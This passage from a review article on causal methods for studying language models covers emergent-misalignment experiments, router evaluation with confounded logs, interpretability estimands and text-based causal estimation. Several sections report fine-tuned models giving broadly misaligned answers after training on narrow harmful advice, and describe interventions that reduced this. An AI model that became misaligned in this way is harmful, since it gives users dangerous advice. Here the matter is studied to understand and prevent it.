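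Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases. But the human-written documents, even reformatted as questions and answers, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents under the same settings. Both content and form therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the model-written style.

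### Putting the original state back

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to measuring mediation. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they patched the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and picked the five heads that moved the original model's internal state furthest towards a "misaligned" direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, three were in the top five for all three copies.

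Then, as each fine-tuned model wrote answers, they replaced the output of its five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced on the same text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Five chosen heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
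| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

In this experiment, the researchers control both the training data and the internal state. Restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, and about 40% in the medical one, without making the answers less coherent. The remaining misalignment must depend on other parts of the network, or on these heads' interactions with them. The estimates are rough because each is based on 144 answers to only nine prompts.

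Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model by moving the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured the relative probability of fixed aligned and misaligned answers. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than matching locations alone, but all three models started from the same weights and were trained in nearly the same way.

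Other results give less support to a single mechanism. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that misalignment directions from different domains had low similarity at every layer, and describes them as largely domain-specific. These studies used different training data and different methods for finding directions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### Suppressing a structure during training

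Researchers can restore an internal state to its earlier value in a finished model to test whether a behaviour still depends on the change in that state. To test whether the behaviour could have developed without the state, they can suppress it throughout training.

An early example is *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, which studied BERT-type models. Early in training, some attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss falls steeply at the same time, and grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. To test whether this order of events was a coincidence, the researchers added a penalty to the loss that discouraged this pattern of attention. The models then failed to develop their usual grammatical abilities. However, suppressing the pattern only briefly at the start of training produced a better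 final model.

The researchers manipulated the internal structure directly and left the training text unchanged. The penalty may also have blocked other uses of attention between the same words, so it doesn't perfectly isolate grammar. The benefit of brief suppression suggests that the pattern competes with other useful things a model could learn early in training.

Nadaf applied a similar idea to emergent misalignment. Before any fine-tuning, he had the 14-billion-weight model process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in internal states reflected the description of the speaker. He extracted a small subspace from these differences for each of medicine, finance, sports and code, and the four subspaces overlapped far more than random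 ones would.

He then removed this subspace from the internal states on every forward pass during fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Adding the subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

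This result is striking, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the kind of bad answers it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0. Perhaps it could not learn to give reckless advice even in one field, so it would have had nothing to generalise. Nadaf points out that the same judge's scores determine both results, so the second isn't independent evidence. The random subspace also probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, and no control matched the amount of activity.

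When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, the effect was much smaller, and misalignment fell by about 36%. The subspace may be necessary for learning the behaviour but only partly necessary for expressing it afterwards. A weaker intervention could also explain the smaller effect.

The effect of suppression also depends on the method. Removing the subspace from the weight gradients instead of the internal states had almost no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. A vector that suppresses a behaviour in a finished model can therefore increase it when researchers use the vector during training.

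### A state that hurts early and helps later

Even without an intervention during training, the effect of an internal state can change between checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied this in the task where John gives a drink to Mary. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer "John", the name that occurs twice, but by the end they strongly prefer "Mary". At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general loss was falling steadily.

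The researchers replaced the internal state at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with either the state from a sentence that had a different name there or a random vector of the same length. The table shows the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many such sentences.

| Checkpoint | Unchanged | State from another sentence | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
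| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

Disrupting the state raised the margin by almost a point early in training and lowered it by more than four points at the end. Both times, the margin ended close to zero. A simple explanation is that the state supplies information about the repeated name at both checkpoints, but the rest of the network uses that information differently at each one.

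Further experiments support this. At step 2,000, replacing the sentence-specific output of 21 attention heads with an average raised the margin by 0.804. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution followed the new name, so they were copying the name they read. The head that most strongly suppresses "John" in the finished model was almost inactive at step 2,000, when it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

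Dahiya and Blondin then copied that head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The margin rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, the same kind of transplant moved the margin 68% and 41% of the way. The later changes to the head's weights are therefore enough to reverse the early preference, though changes elsewhere in the model also contributed to the final ability.

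The dip also occurred in nine other training runs of the smallest model, which used different seeds, data orders or starting weights. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo showed a similar change in causal role, although the early effect in OLMo was tiny (+0.045, compared with −5.137 at the end).

A claim that a component helps or harms a behaviour should therefore name the checkpoint. Patching only the finished model would have shown that the state is essential, but missed that it was harmful earlier. Patching only the early model could have suggested that training would go better without the state, but the suppressing head may need its information later. Dahiya and Blondin intervened on states and weights at particular checkpoints, but only observed the training between them. Learning why copying develops before suppression would require changing the data or holding back the copying heads during training.

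### A network trained on known causal models

In all these studies, nobody knows what the correct internal structure should be. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, avoided this problem by generating the training text from structural causal models they had written themselves. Each model had four variables that followed

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summed over i < j

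where Uⱼ is a small random term and wⱼⱼ is a constant. The weight wᵢⱼ says how Vᵢ affects Vⱼ. Each of the ten weights and constants could be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models.

A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token in two kinds of text. Each data string contained an arbitrary four-letter code for a causal model, up to two interventions, and noisy values for the variables. Each inference string contained observations and interventions for a named model, followed by the correct counterfactual answers. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training text included data strings but no inference strings.

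The language model answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 causal models just as well as about the others. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. It could not have memorised the answers, so it must have learned each causal model's structure from the data strings and applied a general method of inference learned from the other causal models. The manipulation is the choice of training text, and the outcome is behaviour.

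Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes to recover the ten numbers from the model's internal state at the end of the code. From about layer 5, the probes recovered many of the numbers with accuracy well above the chance level of 33%. Accuracy reached 100% for the best-recovered numbers but never got much above 50% for others.

They then tested whether the network uses this internal copy. In one example, they adjusted the state at layer 3 until the probe read w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0, which amounts to adding an arrow from V₁ to V₂. Because they knew the true causal model, they could calculate the correct answer for each of the four variables after this change, and the network's answers matched. This test is stricter than training a direction to produce the desired answers, because the adjustment was chosen only to change the probe's reading.

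However, the published demonstration is a single example, and at layer 3 the probe for w₁₂ was right only about 40% of the time. A probe this inaccurate seems unlikely to change the weight precisely. Success rates over many causal models and weights would show whether the example is typical. The probes were also trained on causal models for which the network had been trained on both kinds of string, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network uses the same internal copy for the 1,000 causal models it had to infer from data alone.

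## What causal inference and language models offer each other

Statisticians developed much of causal inference for situations where they could not run the experiment they wanted. Researchers often can run it on a language model, and a single intervention may take less than a second, so it is unclear whether language models are an opportunity for causal inference or just an unusually easy case. Supporters claim that causal methods help developers build and judge models, that these methods make claims about model internals more rigorous, and that models can help researchers study causes elsewhere. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

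### A router's misleading logs

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that many engineering decisions are treatments in the statistical sense. Each decision has a context X (such as a user's query), a choice A (such as which model answers it) and an outcome Y (such as whether the answer solves the problem). The developer wants to know E[Y(a)], the average outcome if the system always made choice a. Often the only data are logs in which an earlier version of the system made the choices.

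Their main example is a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models, usually to save money on easy queries. Suppose the logs of a router with two models look like this:

| Model | Hard queries solved | Easy queries solved | All queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 450 of 900 (50%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |
| Small | 30 of 100 (30%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

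The small model looks much better overall, yet the large one did better on both kinds of query. Difficulty is a confounder here, because it affects both which model gets the query and whether the answer is right. To remove its influence, we average each model's results over the same mix of queries:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | A = a, X = x]

Half of all logged queries are hard, so the large model's adjusted success rate is (50 + 95)/2 = 72.5%, and the small model's is (30 + 90)/2 = 60%.

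The current router solves 1,385 of 2,000 queries, or about 69%. A developer who believed the raw figures and retired the large model would lower that to 60%. By the adjusted figures, the large model raises the success rate by 20 points on hard queries but only 5 on easy ones, so if it takes a 10-point gain to justify the extra cost, the large model should get only the hard queries.

Weighting gives the same answer by another route. The large model received 90% of the hard queries and 10% of the easy ones. Dividing its successes by those shares gives 450/0.9 + 95/0.1 = 1,450 out of 2,000, which is again 72.5%. Real queries don't come in two tidy kinds, so developers have to estimate both the expected outcome r̂ₐ(x) and the probability p̂(a | x) that the old router chose model a. A doubly robust estimator combines them:

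Ŷₓ(a) = r̂ₐ(x) + 1[A = a] · (Y − r̂ₐ(x)) / p̂(a | x)

The second term corrects the prediction wherever the log contains a real result for model a. With enough data, the average is right if either of the two estimates is right.

All of this rests on assumptions. If the router sent the hardest of the hard queries to the large model, 72.5% is still too low. If it had sent every hard query there, the logs would have no data on how the small model handles them, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap. The result for one query must also not depend on where the router sent the others, but it might if a busy model times out.

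The first two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If a router follows a fixed rule based only on the logged text, there is no hidden confounder, because the text determines every choice. But each text could then have gone to only one model, so there is no overlap. Grouping texts by difficulty restores overlap but risks confounding if the router also used other features of the texts. Adding a little randomness to the router solves both problems if the log records the routing probabilities.

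### How much the corrections gained

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, measured the benefit of correcting for past assignment on SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. They kept only one model's answer per prompt, as in a log, and trained routers on what remained. With cost ignored, a router trained without the correction scored 66.9 out of 100. Fitting a separate outcome model for each language model raised the score to 83.3. Their method, which uses the doubly robust estimate and trains the router directly on how much worse its wrong choices are than the best ones, reached 85.0. A router trained on all 13 answers to every prompt scored 86.0.

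These gains are large, but one corrected variant of an existing router did worse than the uncorrected version at eight of the eleven cost settings.

The logs were also simulated. For each prompt, the simulation favoured models that had scored well on that prompt, so a model with a perfect answer was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of zero. A real router can't know these scores in advance. Because the choice depended on them, the assumption of no hidden confounder holds only as far as the prompt reveals which models will succeed. But overlap was high. If scores run from 0 to 1, every model had at least a 3% chance of getting each prompt, and a real router may distribute prompts far less evenly.

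The result is less impressive for choosing the mix of training data. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights 512 times, on random mixtures of five kinds of data, such as mathematics and code. They then used double machine learning. In this method, flexible models first predict both the treatment and the outcome from the context, here measures of the data's difficulty, complexity and writing quality. Another model then relates the errors in the outcome predictions to the errors in the treatment predictions.

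The researchers used the result to choose a data mixture for a model with 7 billion weights. Their better variant averaged 62.3 on the kinds of test they had optimised for, compared with 60.0 for equal shares of each kind of data. But equal shares scored highest on tests they had held back, at 49.6, compared with 48.0 for that variant and 49.1 for the other.

Since the mixtures were random, there was no confounding for the method to remove. A plain regression on the same runs, with no information about the context, produced a mixture that scored 61.3 on the first set of tests. The causal method therefore added about a point, which could be seed noise. It transferred to a different dataset and a newer 4-billion-weight model, where its mixture averaged 66.7 on mathematics and code, compared with 64.7 for the best mixture from the original 512 runs. Still, the random design deserves most of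 the credit for the causal side of this study.

### Preferences and automated judges

Developers also train and rank models on comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and assumes

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If most people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a funny one, and the funny one to the brief one, their preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can represent. Frauen and colleagues point to newer methods, related to double machine learning, that rely less on the scoring formula. Selection is a separate problem, because if annotators tend to skip long or difficult answers, a ranking of models based on the remaining comparisons may be wrong even when every recorded preference is sincere.

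Automated judges show why identification comes before estimation. If a judge favours long answers and nobody has collected human ratings, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias towards long answers.

A small random sample of human ratings fixes this. Say the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People rate 400 of them and approve 68%, while the judge approved 79% of the same 400. The judge's approval rate is 11 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 69%. If the judge and the people mostly agree, the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the 400 human ratings alone, because the differences between the judge's ratings and the human ratings vary less than the human ratings do. Frauen and colleagues list the size of this gain in practice as an open question. Much of their paper makes a persuasive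 case for where causal methods could help but gives few measurements of how much they do.

### Naming what an internal experiment estimates

Causal inference's main contribution to claims about internals is to require that they be precise. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence still cannot distinguish.

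Some directions in a model's internal state separate the prompts it refuses from those it answers. The claim that such a direction controls refusal could mean that changing it alters the average refusal rate over some set of prompts, or that changing it would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. An average effect doesn't establish the claim about a particular jailbreak, and it doesn't show that the intervention will stop new ones. The average effect would also be the same whether the direction represents refusal itself or harmfulness, which in turn affects whether the model refuses.

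Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how often papers blur such differences. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the reported method supports, but that estimate depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. The annotators treated "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, and many researchers who write it probably mean only that a probe can find the information. The result is good evidence that the vocabulary is ambiguous, but Joshi and colleagues say it doesn't show that the papers' findings are unreliable.

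### Recovering variables from internal states

The theory behind the equivalence classes comes from causal representation learning. Researchers in this field assume that hidden variables c, such as sentiment and topic, produce the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and study when they can recover c from x.

Without further assumptions, they can't. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, explains the difficulty for internal states. If a state is x = Wa, where a holds the values of the features and W their directions, then for any rotation R it is also

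x = (WR)(R⁻¹a)

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two coordinates, sentiment s and topic t. The coordinates (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2 reconstruct the state just as well, but each mixes the two concepts. A perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a coordinate represents sentiment.

Varied data can help identify the concepts in a model's internal states. If two texts differ only in sentiment, the difference between their states points along the sentiment direction. Sparse shift autoencoders use this idea. They train on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, and they provably recover the concepts that varied, apart from their order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. If topic changes every time sentiment does, the method can recover only a blend of the two.

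Song describes sparsity in ordinary sparse autoencoders as the constraint that picks one coordinate system from infinitely many rotated alternatives. Joshi and colleagues are less optimistic, because quite different sparse solutions can fit the same states about equally well. Sparsity narrows the choice, but showing that a remaining solution corresponds to the model's own variables requires further assumptions.

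How much ambiguity matters, and therefore how strong a guarantee is needed, depends on the task. A linear classifier can work with any invertible linear recoding of the concepts. Steering may only require finding the group of coordinates that belongs to a concept, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. It is harder to tell whether a real language model meets the conditions of any such guarantee, because nobody has a list of its true concepts to check against.

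### Whether usefulness is test enough

Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers proposed a more pragmatic standard in 2025. They argued that researchers should pick measurable tasks as proxies for an important goal and judge a method by how well it does on them. By this standard, a probe that catches harmful requests better than the alternatives counts as progress, regardless of what it detects in the model's internal states.

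Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail that task. They cite cases where probes built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse when the kind of text changed.

A pragmatist can answer that example easily, by adding the new kind of text to the test. This works where developers can sample the situations they care about, and a theory of identifiability then adds little. It works less well for a lie detector that was trained on lies a model was instructed to tell, but is meant to catch uninstructed lies, of which nobody has examples. Developers then need a reason to think the detector tracks lying rather than, say, signs of role-play. Identifiability theorems don't supply that reason on their own, because someone still has to argue that the training data varied in the right ways.

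The two positions are closer than they sound, because a score on a stand-in task also has an estimand, which is average performance on a specified set of cases. Researchers can state this in one sentence.

Another objection is that causal inference methods take the variables as given, so someone has to choose them first. Epidemiologists face this problem with obesity. "Does obesity shorten life?" has no definite answer until we say whether weight changes through diet, surgery or illness. In a network, replacing one vector with another is a well-defined intervention, but making the model less truthful isn't, because "truthful" could mean agreeing with the facts or agreeing with what the model internally represents as fact. Causal representation learning has the same problem, since it also has to assume in advance what kind of variables exist.

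Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, give an example of how a benchmark can measure the wrong variable. Someone starts at half past four and has to collect $10,000 at about $800 a stop, with ten minutes between stops. He asks a chatbot whether he will eat before seven. The chatbot correctly answers yes, but in its reasoning it calculates that the job takes 200 minutes, which would end at ten to eight. A benchmark that counts only right answers would still credit the model with good reasoning.

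The objection is correct, and no formula removes the need for judgement. Researchers can make that judgement open to challenge by writing down the definition, having people check a sample of the labels, and publishing the labelling procedure with the code. Leeb and colleagues add that an imperfect causal model can be useful, as long as its assumptions are explicit enough for others to test. Naming the estimand helps because researchers must then say what they mean by "truthful" before they report an effect on it.

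### Adjusting for everything else in a text

Language models can also help with causal questions about people. Suppose political scientists want to know whether mentioning military service makes voters warmer towards a candidate. In a 2016 experiment, 1,886 people each rated up to four candidate biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers assigned the biographies at random, so readers of veterans' biographies resembled the other readers. But the biographies could also differ in length or in what they said about education, so the text contained confounders as well as the treatment.

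Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a model's internal states to adjust for the rest of the text:

1. Have an open model write each biography, or repeat an existing one word for word, without random sampling. Save the internal state at the last token.
2. Train a small network to compress this state into a shorter vector and to predict the rating from it, separately for texts with and without military service.
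3. Estimate from the shorter vector how probable it is that the text mentions military service.
4. Combine the two predictions in a doubly robust estimate of the average effect.

The second step has to compress the state because, in this set-up, the full state determines the text, including whether it mentions military service (the treatment). Texts with the same state either all have the treatment or all lack it, so there is no overlap between treated and untreated texts. The shorter vector should drop the treatment but keep whatever else helps to predict the rating. Earlier methods based on BERT also trained their vectors to predict the treatment, which brings back the overlap problem.

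*The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes the same conflict, in which an adjustment has to capture enough of the text to remove confounding, but not so much that it reveals the treatment. It masks the words that signal the treatment before computing the representation. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate the texts themselves by steering a model with sparse-autoencoder features. They find that simple estimates are still badly biased, and correct the bias by residualising the covariates, which means subtracting the part of them that the treatment predicts.

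Imai and Nakamura tested their method on 4,000 generated biographies with simulated ratings, so they knew the true effect. When the treatment and the confounders were clearly different features, the method had less bias than the BERT methods, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Every method, including theirs, did badly when they chose two overlapping topics as treatment and confounder. They call the necessary condition separability, which means that the treatment can be changed while the other relevant features stay the same. Estimated treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 are a warning that this condition fails.

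They then analysed the real ratings.

| Method | Estimated effect of military service | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, outcome model only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, double machine learning | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The true effect is unknown, but an estimate of 45.7 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe. Both BERT methods gave every observation a treatment probability below 1% or above 99%, leaving essentially no comparable texts. The new estimate is more credible mainly because it avoids that failure. It still depends on the last token's state retaining everything relevant about the biography, and on a rule that counted any text containing "military", "veteran" or "army" as treated. Only 362 of 5,291 ratings were for such texts.

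### Test data with known effects

Methods for estimating causal effects are hard to test on real data because we see only one potential outcome per person. Researchers therefore simulate data, usually by writing the equations for the treatment or the outcome by hand. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) uses a language model in place of these handwritten equations.

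The user draws a causal graph and lists the allowed phrases for each variable. In a toy example, the weather affects both whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside and the runner's marathon time. To generate each variable, the program gives the model only the phrases chosen for that variable's direct causes, computes the probability of each allowed phrase, and samples one. The user's graph determines what can affect what, even where it contradicts common sense, and the model determines how strong each effect is. To get a counterfactual, the program keeps everything upstream of the treatment, changes the treatment, and regenerates the rest.

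Generating the rest again resembles Beckers's rule for counterfactuals and could raise the same dispute about random draws. Bynum and Cho avoid that dispute in their main benchmark by using a log-probability as the outcome. The model computes this deterministically, so the effect for each simulated patient is exact.

That benchmark has 14 variables about breast cancer patients. The treatment is the tumour's level of a protein called PD-L1, and the outcome is the probability the language model gives to one of the therapy plans. There are 1,000 datasets per language model, 20 for each of 50 sets of phrasings. When the estimation methods could use all the variables, BART, a method based on many small decision trees, explained the most variation in effects between patients on average. When Bynum and Cho hid age, medical conditions, medication and menopausal status, no method predicted individual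 effects well, and the intervals meant to cover those effects became too wide to be useful for making decisions.

A test like this can show that a method goes wrong when an assumption fails, and by how much, without anyone choosing equations that favour a particular method. It can't show which method is best for real patients. In GPT-2, PD-L1 had no effect on average on the probability of one therapy plan, while in Llama 3 8B a higher level always made that plan more probable. The "known effects" are therefore facts about a particular model's text predictions, and the medical labels mostly don't matter. Results also depend on phrasing, which is why the researchers needed so many versions, and a model may produce variables that are barely related.

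### Where experiments are cheap

For much of this, developers can run an experiment instead of relying on observational data. They can send old queries to both models, or let the router choose at random for a small share of traffic. Researchers built SPROUT by collecting answers from all 13 models. Even if they could have collected only one answer per prompt, choosing the model at random would have made the correction for confounding unnecessary. Researchers can also run experiments in most work on prompts and internal states, so methods for observational data add little there.

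A randomised experiment still needs an estimand, and interference or a treatment that changes two things at once can still distort its results. Most mistakes in experiments on language models have been of these kinds.

Observational methods remain useful where the outcome depends on people. A developer can generate a new answer to last year's query, but can't ask last year's user how satisfied they would have been with it. Users' reasons for choosing a model also affect how they judge it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) therefore combines logs, in which the choice of model is confounded, with some randomised data that can identify what the logs can't. The biographies are a similar case, because new readers are harder to get than new texts. Full training runs are expensive to repeat, which is why difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity were useful there too.

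Agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are the hardest case. Suppose a developer wants to use old logs to find out whether a cheaper model could take over halfway through a task. Every file and error message after that point results from the original model's actions, so replaying the log with the new model tests it in a situation it would not have created. The developer could instead rerun the task from the switch, but only if they can restore the environment, and each rerun may be long and expensive.

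Standard corrections give more weight to logged actions that the new system would also have taken. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out that this requires overlap between the two systems' actions, and that a model that acts by writing free text gives almost no probability to most of what another model would write. The paper measures the error from simple replay and leaves a better estimator to future work.
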